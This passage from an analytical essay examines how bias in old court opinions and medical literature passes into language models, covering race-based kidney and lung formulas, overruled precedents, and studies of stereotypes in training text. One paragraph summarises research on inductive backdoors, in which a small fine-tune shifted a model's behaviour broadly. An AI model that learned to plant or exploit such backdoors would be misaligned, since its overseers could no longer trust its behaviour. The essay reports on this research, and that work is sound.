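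The objection applies well to *Gannaway v. Tarpley*, an 1860 Tennessee dispute between a father and his children over who owned a woman named Amy and her ten children. A modern court has cited it for the rule that a will's own wording is the best guide to its meaning. The facts are appalling, but the rule would be the same if the dispute had been over land.

It works badly for *Largent v. Berry*, an 1856 North Carolina case. Ziff describes how the state relied on the case in 2012 to keep a collection of documents that a Colonel Johnson had lent it in 1910. The state argued that under *Largent* the loan ended when the colonel died and the papers became state property. The appeals court disagreed, because *Largent* had applied a special rule for parents who handed an enslaved person to a child, and that rule did not govern loans in general. The state's lawyers had described the slavery context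 in their brief but had not realised that it affected the legal rule.

*Townshend v. Townshend* is harder to judge. John Townshend, a Maryland slaveholder, left a will that freed the people he enslaved and gave them his land, because he believed God would otherwise punish him. His relatives said this belief was a delusion. In 1848 Maryland's highest court indicated that the evidence could support their claim. In doing so, it became one of the first American courts to recognise the "insane delusion" rule, which lets a court set aside a will that results from a deranged belief. After years of litigation, the people named in the will were still enslaved. Courts still apply the rule, which critics say encourages them to punish unpopular beliefs.

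Simard argues that the Maryland judges probably wanted to discourage slaveholders from freeing people, which seems plausible given the politics of the time. But an English court had applied the rule to a will 22 years earlier, and New York and Pennsylvania adopted it five years after Maryland without citing *Townshend*. The rule would probably be part of American law even without that case.

Simard's test for reopening a rule covers far fewer cases than he counts as cited. The clearest candidates are rules where slavery influenced the decision, the decision changed the law, and the change does harm now. A language model that learns from *Gannaway* to read a will by its wording will give every family the same advice. The number of slave cases still cited shows how long courts keep using old material, but it is poor evidence that they treat groups unequally today. Evidence of unequal treatment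 has to come from how judges write and what they decide.

### Bias in opinions and sentences

Researchers can use word embeddings to measure associations in a large body of text. A program gives each word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They can then check whether one group's names are closer to pleasant or to unpleasant words. In *Racial Bias in Legal Language* (2019), Rice, Rhodes and Nteta did this with more than six million US court opinions and found that African American names were closer to unpleasant words than European American names were.

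This does not show that the judges were hostile. Criminal opinions are full of unpleasant words, and the result could partly reflect who ends up in criminal court, which may itself reflect unequal policing. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, argued that the usual tests suit legal text poorly and designed their own. They still found racial and gender stereotypes across several large areas of law. Leaving out the older opinions did not remove these stereotypes, so a developer could not solve the problem simply by training on recent cases.

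Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, connected language to behaviour. For each federal appeals judge they measured how strongly the judge's opinions linked men with careers and women with families. In terms of embeddings, this is the similarity between two differences,

slant = similarity(male − female, career − family),

where a higher value means more stereotyped language. Because courts assign cases to these judges more or less at random, the researchers could compare how different judges handled similar cases. Judges with more slanted language voted more conservatively in cases about gender. They also assigned fewer opinions to female colleagues, cited fewer opinions by women, and were more likely to reverse a trial judge if she was a woman. The wording probably didn't cause any of this. It is more likely a sign of attitudes that also affected the decisions,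 and a model trained on the opinions sees that wording even when the judge never makes a general statement about women.

Criminal sentences also differ between groups. The US Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) found that Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men's after it accounted for criminal history, type of offence and other recorded factors. The gap was 4.7% among men sentenced to prison, so differences in who got probation explain much of the overall gap. Women received sentences 29.2% shorter than men's. Some of these gaps may reflect relevant facts missing from the Commission's data, such as who was caring for children.

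Part of the racial gap in federal sentences arises before a judge is involved. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, found that prosecutors' initial choice of charges, particularly charges that carry a mandatory minimum, explained most of the difference in sentences between Black and white people arrested for the same crimes. The court's opinion then accurately reports the charge and the minimum but doesn't mention defendants who did the same thing and faced a lesser charge.

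Two Florida studies suggest that comparing broad racial categories can miss some of the bias. Blair, Judd and Chapleau (2004) found that Black and white prisoners with similar criminal records had received similar sentences, but that within each group, people with more typically African facial features had received longer ones. In the other study, having a stereotypically Black first name was associated with 409 more days in prison. Names also vary with family income and neighbourhood, so this difference can't be attributed to race alone.

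### Pricing a child's future

When someone's negligence disables a child, a US court has to estimate what the child would have earned as an adult. Expert witnesses often start from tables of average pay and working life, which may be broken down by sex and sometimes by race. In simple form,

lost earnings = expected yearly pay × expected years of work,

with an adjustment for the fact that the money comes early. Suppose a table gives men $60,000 a year for 38 years and women $48,000 for 32 years. Before that adjustment, a baby boy with a severe brain injury would receive $2.28 million and a baby girl with the same injury $1.54 million. The table could be perfectly accurate about past earnings. But it also carries past pay discrimination, and the years that earlier generations of women spent at home, into the award for a girl who has never had a job.

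Defenders of the tables argue that damages should replace what the victim lost, so courts should use the most accurate forecast available. Manski and colleagues make a similar argument for using race in medical predictions. The argument is weaker here because a baby injured today would be working in the 2050s and 2060s, and nobody knows what the earnings gaps will be by then. Avraham and Yuracko add in *Torts and Discrimination* that the tables create a bad incentive, since a company has less reason to take care in a Black neighbourhood if injuring children there costs less.

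Some courts and legislatures have restricted the use of race, ethnicity or gender in calculating damages. In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (2015), a New York case about a boy with lead poisoning, the defence wanted to use his Hispanic ethnicity as evidence that he was unlikely to get an advanced degree. Federal judge Jack Weinstein refused to allow this on constitutional grounds, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Since 2020, California has barred courts from reducing damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender. Members of Congress proposed a ban for federal courts in 2016 and again in 2019, but neither bill passed. Where no ban applies, a chatbot that used gender-based tables to estimate the value of a girl's claim might be describing local practice correctly.

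### The football settlement

Under the National Football League's settlement over brain injuries, retired players could claim money for dementia if medical tests showed that their thinking had declined far enough. Doctors usually had no scores from before a player's career, so they estimated his earlier ability from the average for similar people, and the averages they commonly used differed by race.

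Researchers had developed the race-based averages to avoid diagnosing dementia in healthy Black patients, who scored lower on these tests on average, possibly in part because of worse schooling. In the settlement, the same adjustment made it harder for Black players to qualify for payment. Suppose the expected score is 50 for a white player and 45 for a Black player, and a claim requires a score at least 10 points below the expected one. If both score 38, the white player is 12 points below and qualifies, while the Black player is 7 points below and does not. The lung formula likewise lowered the expected result, which made poor results look normal.

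Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued the NFL in 2020. The league agreed the next year to stop using race in scoring dementia tests, and a judge approved the change in March 2022. That August, the Associated Press reported that the first rescoring of old tests had newly qualified 61 men for dementia awards. Nearly 250 more showed early signs of dementia that entitled them to further testing and treatment. Because the men's test answers had not changed, these results are clearer evidence of unequal treatment than any count of citations.

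### Old opinions as training text

Court opinions are attractive training text because they are public, carefully written and, in the United States, free of copyright. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) assembled 256 gigabytes of legal text for training language models in *Pile of Law*, including opinions, contracts, regulations and legislative records. They acknowledge that the dataset includes discriminatory precedent. But a model trained without *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which upheld racial segregation in 1896, would lack the context to explain what the Supreme Court rejected in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

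A lawyer who opens *Plessy* on Westlaw sees a warning that Westlaw's owner has added beside the opinion. A model trained on the opinions alone gets only the 1896 text, and has to learn from other documents that the decision is no longer good law.

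## How patterns in training text shape a model's answers

When someone asks a chatbot how to read a lung test, the model does not look up a textbook. It answers from its parameters, which a 1994 textbook, a 2023 guideline and a student's undated lecture notes may all have helped to set. (Some chatbots search the web first. The pages they find then become part of the prompt, but the model still processes them with the same parameters.)

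### Text from every decade at once

A model trained only on text from one period gives answers that reflect that period. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including scientific journals and case law. When a user raised the prospect of a second world war, talkie answered that it was unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

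Ordinary models have no period of their own. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how well several models predicted short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Their measure is

surprisingness = total penalty ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes),

where the penalty is the negative logarithm described earlier, so a low value means that the model found the wording predictable. For models trained only on old text, surprisingness began to climb around the date when their text ended. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed nearly flat across three centuries and fell slightly for recent decades. The test covers events, not medical or legal rules, but it suggests that ordinary training leaves a model about as much at home in 1850 as in 1990.

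The effect on an answer can be written as a sum over periods:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(period | question) × P(answer | question, period).

A model doesn't carry out this sum, but a well-fitted one behaves roughly as if it did. The first factor is a weight for how strongly the question's wording points to each period. If a question has no date or dated vocabulary, the weights are close to each period's share of the text on that topic. A question that mentions a 2023 guideline puts most of the weight on recent text.

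A little extra training can shift these weights. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a modern model on a small set of extra examples in which the right answers were outdated names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Since the extra training never mentioned telegraphs, the model must already have linked them to old bird names through the period they share. Patterns from the older text were therefore still in the model and could appear together in its answers. This doesn't show that ordinary questions have the same effect, since the researchers had changed the model's parameters. An old-fashioned term in a patient's question might tilt the answer slightly in the same way, but this is a guess.

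### Seventy passages in a hundred

Suppose the training text contains 100 passages on how to interpret a Black patient's lung test, and 70 of them apply race adjustment. As with the hospital's notes, a well-fitted model gives that continuation a probability near 0.7. Suppose also that 80 of the passages date from before the American Thoracic Society changed its advice in 2023, and 68 of those adjust for race, while only 2 of the 20 later ones do. For an undated question, the sum is

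0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70.

If the user asks what current guidance recommends, and this moves 90% of the weight to the later passages, it becomes

0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.175.

The model has learned the current rule in both cases, but with the undated question it will probably give the old one.

How often it does so also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the program that runs the model favours likely continuations. With two options, an option of probability p comes out with probability

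p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)),

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model applies race adjustment in 70% of its answers. At 0.5 the figure is 84%, and at 0.2 it is 99%. At zero the model always picks the likelier option, so everyone who asks the undated question gets race adjustment. Someone who read the 100 passages would notice that the authors disagree, but someone who reads the answer would not. The same rule turns the 17.5% into zero, so it helps patients whenever the better practice is also the more common one in the relevant text.

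In real training, popular passages appear many times, one recommendation can be worded in hundreds of ways, and post-training shifts the probabilities again. Even so, researchers have seen models trained on legal cases predict the majority outcome every time. Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, trained a language model to predict from the facts of a case whether the court would dismiss or approve it. The court had dismissed 76% of the 59,709 cases in the training set. Some versions of the model predicted dismissal for every case until the researchers gave approvals extra weight in training. Always predicting dismissal does well by the usual measure, accuracy. It would have been right for 81% of the test cases, while the four versions reported in detail scored between 70% and 81%.

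In the Swiss texts, words that describe people can also help predict a case's outcome. "Hausfrau" (housewife) appeared 144 times in the training passages, and 44% of those appearances were in cases that ended in approval, compared with 24% of all cases. The difference may only reflect the kinds of dispute in which a court has reason to mention that someone is a housewife, but a model trained to predict outcomes can use the word regardless.

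### Tracing stereotypes to the text

The best evidence that models take stereotypes from their training text comes from models whose training text is public. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They tested these with pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence, so 50% is neutral.

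In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the score rose fastest in the first 7% of the initial training, while the model was also picking up basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through post-training. To connect the scores with the text, the researchers used pointwise mutual information,

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))],

which is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts. If "nurse" is in 1% of passages and "she" in 20%, chance predicts both words in 0.2% of them. If both actually appear in 0.6%, the PMI is log 3. For each pair of sentences, they compared the PMI of the stereotyped wording with that of the alternative. This difference did not predict the model's preferences at the start of training, when its parameters were random. From step 2,000 it did, in both OLMo 2 and a second model, Pythia, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency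 and sentence length. Pythia's training text, a public collection called the Pile, includes medical papers and US court opinions.

This is what inheritance predicts, but it is still a correlation. To test whether changing the text changes the model, Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their mix of training text. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of the benchmarks they used, but moved race scores up on one and down on the other. Filtering one collection for quality raised the overall score on one benchmark by 3.7 points. These effects are small, and some may be due to chance. Ten models trained on identical text with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text) differed by up to 3.9 points on the same benchmark, and by 19.4 points on stereotypes about physical appearance.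 These ten models were smaller, so the comparison is rough. The 25-model experiment is also a weak test of inheritance, because all the mixtures consisted mostly of web text and probably contained much the same stereotypes.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained only on text published before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one wrote what looked like demographic analysis, with made-up numbers. But when the prompt was the opening of a news item from Warsaw that named no group, the larger model continued with a birth notice. These few samples can't establish a rate, but they suggest that old prejudice appears mostly when the prompt raises a related topic. A prompt that mentions a patient's race could therefore bring out material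 that a question about a fracture, with no mention of race, would not.

Talkie could allow a much better experiment. Levine and colleagues also built a modern twin, which has the same design and used the same amount of computation but learned from recent web text. They have compared the two on general knowledge, language and arithmetic. Giving both models the same patients and the same custody disputes would show fairly directly what the older text contributes, though not perfectly. Some later text slipped into talkie's training, which is why it knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and its post-training relied on two modern Claude models. Old printed text also leaves out most of the people who lived at the time. When a historian asked talkie to invent characters, it mostly produced physicians, journalists and gentlemen, the sort of people who were publishing then, according to *Are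 "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*

*Cross-Care* (2024), an early attempt to link training text to model behavior in medicine, counted how often the Pile mentions particular diseases alongside particular demographic groups. The models' estimates of which groups have which diseases differed substantially from actual US rates, and the usual post-training methods did little to fix this mismatch. One possible cause is that researchers write about a disease in one group more often than the group's share of patients would suggest.

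If medical text carries more stereotypes than general text, extra training on it should make a model's answers more stereotyped. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*. They removed signs of the patient's sex from 958 French patient records and asked nine models to guess it from details such as occupation and alcohol use. The three models with extra medical training leaned the same way as general models from the same families, but slightly more strongly. However, two of the three were built on Llama 3 and compared with the later Llama 3.3, so the medical text was not the only difference. Guessing that a retired labourer is a man may also be statistically reasonable. The guess becomes harmful if it overrides the record, for instance if the model suggests menstrual problems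 for a patient whom the notes describe as male.

### What post-training changes and what it leaves

Post-training works well at preventing stereotyped answers to direct questions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotype but didn't contain enough information to answer. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it couldn't tell. The researchers then gave eight models the less obviously sensitive task of writing one of two group labels beside each word in a list. In one response, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

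Each response's score is the share of stereotyped answers in one half of the list plus the share in the other half, minus 1. An even split scores 0 and a fully stereotyped response scores 1. When GPT-4 labeled school subjects "boy" or "girl", it gave five of seven sciences to boys and five of seven humanities to girls, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. The eight models together showed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. People make the same associations, but less uniformly than GPT-4 did with race. GPT-4 would be this uniform if it turned a majority in its training text into a rule, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the frequencies in that text.

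Testing a model before and after post-training can show which stage of training a bias comes from. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind*. When they asked whether the model agreed with statements linking Black people to guilt, weapons and other negative things, post-training cut the biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. The 49.6% may mean little, because models are bad at answering questions before post-training. But when they asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", post-training raised the stereotyped matches from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

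Sun and colleagues explain the increase as a kind of colour-blindness. After post-training, the model tended to process "black" in these lists as a colour, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racism did not apply. When they made race more prominent in the internal processing of a smaller version of the model, stereotyped matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the model is treating "black" as a colour, some of the 91.4% isn't about race, because revolvers are often black and English also uses the word for bad moods and bad days. When the researchers stated that the words were colours, the figure was almost the same, at 93.6%. A medical prompt that describes "a 45-year-old Black man" has no such ambiguity, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would treat him.

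Yahia and colleagues found much smaller changes from post-training. Across three model families, it changed the average preference for stereotypes about professions by −8.9% to +14.1% and slightly reduced the preference for racial stereotypes. They also copied internal signals in both directions between the models from before and after post-training, and the signals had nearly the same effect either way. Post-training had apparently left the mechanisms behind the stereotypes in place.

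The two studies may be compatible. Yahia and colleagues measured probabilities in models with about one billion parameters, while Sun and colleagues counted the choices of a much larger model that always gave its most likely answer. If post-training raised the probability of one of two answers from 48% to 55%, that small shift would reverse such a model's choice.

Many newer models reason before they answer, which could give the fairness training more chance to take effect. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-association test on models from 2024 and 2025, using the fifteen stereotypes that Bai and colleagues had found most consistently. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. For OpenAI, they had to compare two different models, and the average was 0.41 for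 GPT-4.1, without reasoning, and 0.13 for o3, with it. The score hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 to 0.49) or Llama 3.3 (0.46 both times).

Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the faintly negative tone of the word "cause", which often appears next to words like "damage". Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, some models detect and avoid stereotypes when they reason, but the underlying association remains. Reasoning may not help in cases where nothing looks like a stereotype.

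The medical results are less encouraging. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 24 medical versions of the test and gave them to ten models in mid-2025. The average score for race was 0.61, the highest of their six categories, and reasoning did not significantly reduce bias. The finding about reasoning comes from comparing two DeepSeek models, so it does not contradict the large drops for Claude and o3. In their decision test, a model invented a white patient and a Black patient and then had to pick which was more likely to follow treatment, a question that has no good answer and that few doctors would ask.

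### Other explanations

An unfair pattern in a model's answers does not necessarily come from old text. Human raters are another obvious possible source, since they score answers during post-training and may share their society's prejudices. But Llama 3 70B's rate of stereotyped matches was 64.1% before any rater had scored an answer, so raters can't explain that part. They could have contributed to the later rise to 91.4%, although the colour explanation can account for it without them.

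In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky took models whose initial training used different text and swapped the examples used to teach them to follow instructions. The resulting models resembled those with the same initial training more than those with the same instruction examples. The researchers studied reasoning errors like those psychologists find in people, so the result applies to racial or gender bias only by analogy.

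Post-training can also overcorrect. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the stereotyped matches fell to 38.5%, well below the neutral 50%. The hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which models favoured women and Black candidates, fit the same explanation. One model can therefore show opposite biases depending on whether a prompt uses a name or a colour word, and an audit that tested only one of these would miss one of the biases.

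The design of a test also affects how much bias it finds. Bai and colleagues had models compare two people because psychologists have found that comparisons reveal bias that doesn't show in separate judgments. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, reports that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions without comparisons, though it was still not perfectly even-handed. Patients usually ask only about themselves, so the comparison tests probably overstate the problem for them. The tests may be a better guide for a hospital that uses a model to rank a waiting list.

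In the same version of the paper, a model's word associations predicted its decisions, but the researchers put both tasks into a single prompt. The model's list of associations was therefore part of its input when it made the decision, and some of the link may just be the model staying consistent with that list.

Finally, a model can form a bias that it did not learn from historical text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly assign members of invented groups to tasks. The groups did not differ and appeared in no old journal or court opinion, but the models still came to sort them into different tasks. This kind of bias matters most for systems that make many decisions and learn from the results, and much less for a chatbot that answers one question about a rash.

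### Auditing a model without its training text

Yahia and colleagues could count words in samples of the training text for OLMo 2 and Pythia because the models' developers published that text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba do not publish theirs, although anyone can download Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Even with access, the size and variety of web text make its imbalances hard to detect and measure, as the review *AI biases as asymmetries* points out.

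Researchers who have the training text can sometimes find the document behind an answer. Luo and colleagues found that their model, which was supposed to contain no information from after 1913, had information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act. They traced this to later volumes of a long-running series that had been added to the collection under the series' starting date. Nobody outside OpenAI could trace an answer from ChatGPT this way.

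Most audits of medical and legal advice test closed models like these. They can show that the advice differs between groups, and often by how much, but not that the difference came from old journals or court opinions. A match with historical bias is only weak evidence of that. Suppose a model recommends weaker pain relief for Black patients. Old medical notes could have caused this, but so could raters with the same prejudice, or recent web pages unrelated to medicine. The case that the model learned the bias from old texts is stronger if it showed the same difference before post-training, but outsiders can check this only if the developer releases that earlier version.

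The evidence that a biased answer comes from training text is strongest when the answer contains something too specific to have come from anywhere else. For example, a model that multiplies a Black patient's estimated kidney function by 1.159 learned to do so from text that contains the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. General prejudice might lead a rater to prefer a harsher answer about a Black patient, but it would not lead them to that number.

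## Outdated medical and legal claims stated as current

Some inherited bias is visible in a single answer. If a chatbot tells a nurse to multiply a Black patient's kidney result by 1.159, a kidney specialist can recognise the outdated 2009 formula without seeing what the chatbot would have advised for a white patient. Bias of this kind can appear as a displaced claim, which was once the accepted rule but has since been replaced, or as a discredited claim, which never had good evidence behind it, such as the belief that Black people have thicker skin.

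Spotting either kind takes some knowledge. The kidney formula that the National Kidney Foundation now recommends, as given in *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, is

eGFR = 142 × min(creatinine ÷ κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine ÷ κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female,

where κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The 2009 formula starts with 141 and has a similar exponent for creatinine, so most patients would never notice that they had received the old one. Which one counts as old also depends on where they live, since the European laboratory federation still supports the 2009 formula without its race term.

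### Outdated or biased?

An outdated claim is historical bias only if it treated groups differently without justification, which the old advice on bed rest did not. If a chatbot uses the old race multiplier to raise a Black patient's estimated kidney function, and so tells him he can't yet join the transplant list, its advice is both outdated and hard to defend. If it uses the same multiplier to set a drug dose, the advice is still outdated in the United States, but the case for calling it biased is weaker because the original studies did measure a difference. Advice can also be biased without being outdated. For example, a chatbot might use women's pay tables to estimate an injured girl's future earnings in a state that still allows this.

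The largest medical test of outdated answers mostly covers claims that are outdated but not biased. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) gave eight models 512 questions on which systematic reviews, which pool existing studies, had changed their conclusions. For example, reviewers could not tell in 2011 whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little. The models had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Between 32% and 41% of their answers matched the old conclusion.

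Random guessing among three options would match the old conclusion 33% of the time, and a model that always answered "not enough information" would match it 46% of the time, because that was the most common old conclusion. So some of the apparent staleness may just be caution. Vladika and colleagues have better evidence of staleness from the public training text of OLMo 2, one of the eight models. The titles of older reviews generally appear there more often than those of newer ones, whose conclusions have had less time to spread. But these results are evidence of staleness and not of bias, because out-of-date advice about antibiotics is equally out of date for every child.

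### Nine questions about race

In the best-known test of whether chatbots repeat discredited racial claims, Omiye and colleagues put nine questions to four chatbots between May and August 2023. The chatbots were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Each was asked every question five times, for 45 responses per chatbot. Two physicians checked every response for debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

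All four chatbots correctly denied that white people have larger brains than Black people, and they mostly gave good answers about the genetic basis of race. GPT-4 was right about pain thresholds in every run, but some of Claude's responses claimed a biological difference. All four described racial differences in skin thickness that don't exist.

The chatbots also did badly on questions about kidney and lung function. In some runs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended a race-based kidney formula and justified it with the old claim about muscle mass, even when race wasn't part of the question. All four chatbots gave race-based answers when asked how to calculate lung capacity for a Black man or a Black woman, but none brought up race when asked without reference to it. One GPT-4 response put normal lung values for Black people 10–15% lower than for white people.

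The age of GPT-4's training text partly excuses its answers about lungs and kidneys, but not its answers about skin. Most of that text ended in September 2021, and the lung answer was standard teaching when it was written. The American Thoracic Society changed its advice only in April 2023, a month before the test began. The kidney task force published its final recommendation in September 2021, so GPT-4 had little chance to learn the new formula, although critics had been attacking the race term for some time.

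The chatbots did best on notorious claims and worst on claims built into technical formulas. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback during post-training may have corrected the models' answers on sensitive topics. That explanation would fit the finding that post-training works best on questions that openly invite a stereotype, but outsiders could not check it for these models.

Many of the bad answers appeared in only some of the five runs. If a chatbot gives such an answer one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and the chance that all five runs miss it is 33% (0.8^5). So a small test that finds no bad answers is only weak evidence that the problem is gone.

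### Later tests of medical claims

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) describes how Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, answered the same nine questions. The model did well on genetics, brain size and, this time, lung capacity. But it still described false racial differences in skin thickness, and it recommended kidney function calculators that include a race term over newer ones that don't.

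Five physicians and five specialists in health equity rated the answers for bias. Only one person in each group flagged the answer about skin, and most raters did not flag the kidney answers. The paper suggests that tiredness or the breadth of the task may have made the raters less sensitive. Some may also have seen the old formula as a mistake rather than as bias. Even when an outdated claim is visible in a single answer, readers will notice it only if they know the current rule and are looking for the claim.

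The way a model explains a formula may differ from the way it estimates a result from a patient's data. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 formula to each model's estimates. The fitted multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

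If each model estimates a white patient's kidney function at 18, these multipliers give a Black patient with the same blood test about 20.8 from GPT-4, 22.1 from Claude and 18.1 from Gemini. The GPT-4 and Claude results are above the transplant-list threshold of 20.

GPT-4's multiplier is close to the 1.159 in the 2009 formula, and Claude's is closer to the 1.21 in the older MDRD formula, so both models probably learned the adjustment from text containing one or both formulas. But they weren't simply calculating either one. GPT-4's estimates averaged 112, while the 2009 formula gives an average of 97 for the same patients. An early training cutoff is a poor explanation for Claude's result, because that version came out in October 2024, three years after the task force's recommendation.

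The lung results were much weaker. GPT-4 predicted that Black men could breathe out 0.013 litres less than white men of the same age and height, and that Black women could breathe out 0.162 litres less than white women. The old equations would lower a prediction of 4 litres by about half a litre. The difference for men is close to zero, though Han and colleagues count the result as a refuted racial assumption that persists. In 2023, GPT-4 had stated the full 10–15% difference in words, but its numerical predictions barely reflected it.

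Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race in AI*, gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the false statements about Black and white bodies that Hoffman and colleagues had shown to 222 medical trainees. GPT-4 endorsed 9% of them, the trainees 12% and Gemini Pro 24%, with a rating of "possibly true" counted as endorsement for both models and trainees. The difference between GPT-4 and the trainees was not statistically significant. The models' figures may be somewhat high because the prompts included a real trainee's age, sex and year of study, and the models may have been imitating a student.

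Newer versions of ChatGPT did not steadily become less biased. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote prompts to expose the model's weaknesses. Reviewers examined the responses to 376 of these prompts and found bias in 30 from GPT-3.5, 20 from GPT-4 and 29 from GPT-4o. The racially biased responses again included some on estimating kidney function.

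In the same test, GPT-3.5 responded acceptably to 81 prompts (21.5%) that a later version answered unacceptably. The unacceptable responses include invented facts and privacy failures as well as bias, and some of the reversals may be due to chance, since a model's responses vary from run to run. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that an upgrade has fixed an old error.

The newest model in any of these tests of racial claims dates from October 2024, so the tests don't show what a patient would be told in late 2026. Current models may well do better. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already almost dropped the race term from its kidney estimates, so the error was avoidable even then. But developers can't rely on the old formula disappearing. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) notes that a benchmark for clinical calculations still includes a kidney equation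 with a race coefficient of 1.212. Training a model to score well on that benchmark would reward it for adjusting for race whenever a question called for that equation.

### Overruled cases

In law, the clearest outdated claim is one that relies on an overruled decision. A careless check can miss this error because the case exists and roughly matches the chatbot's description, whereas a lawyer who searches for an invented case will find nothing.

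Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each pairing an overruling decision with what it overruled. They gave the models the full text of the overruling opinion, typically more than 17,000 words, and asked which case or cases it had overruled. An answer counted as correct only if it named all of them. GPT-5 answered correctly for 82% of the pairs with an overruling decision from 1954 or later, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from 1810 to 1881.

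The earliest period has only 17 pairs, so the 35% represents six correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11 of the 17 right, and its accuracy on modern cases was only ten percentage points higher than on the earliest ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to training text that consists mainly of modern legal writing. If they are right, the models do worse on early cases because their training text contains too little old law, which is almost the opposite of a bias toward outdated law. Early judges may also have been less explicit when they overruled a case.

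Because each prompt contained the overruling opinion, the test measures reading rather than recall. It doesn't show how often a chatbot would rely on an overruled case when answering an ordinary legal question. A second task comes closer to that problem. The researchers again supplied the opinion, but they named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, which it always had. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs, while GPT-5 rarely abstained but wrongly answered "no" for 55. A wrong "no" is more dangerous to a client than an "unknown" because it treats an overruled case as good law.

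Most of these errors may have nothing to do with bias. One of the overruled cases, *Crain v. United States*, concerned whether a conviction could stand if the defendant had never formally entered a plea. Two others concerned what juries may hear about a murder victim's family. An error about any of these cases could mislead a client, but none of the rules singled out a group such as women or Black defendants. By contrast, a chatbot's answer that relied on *Bowers v. Hardwick* would be both outdated and biased, because that case allowed states to make gay sex a crime until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2003. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy by period and not by whether the old rule discriminated, so their results don't show whether models handle cases like *Bowers* better or worse than others.

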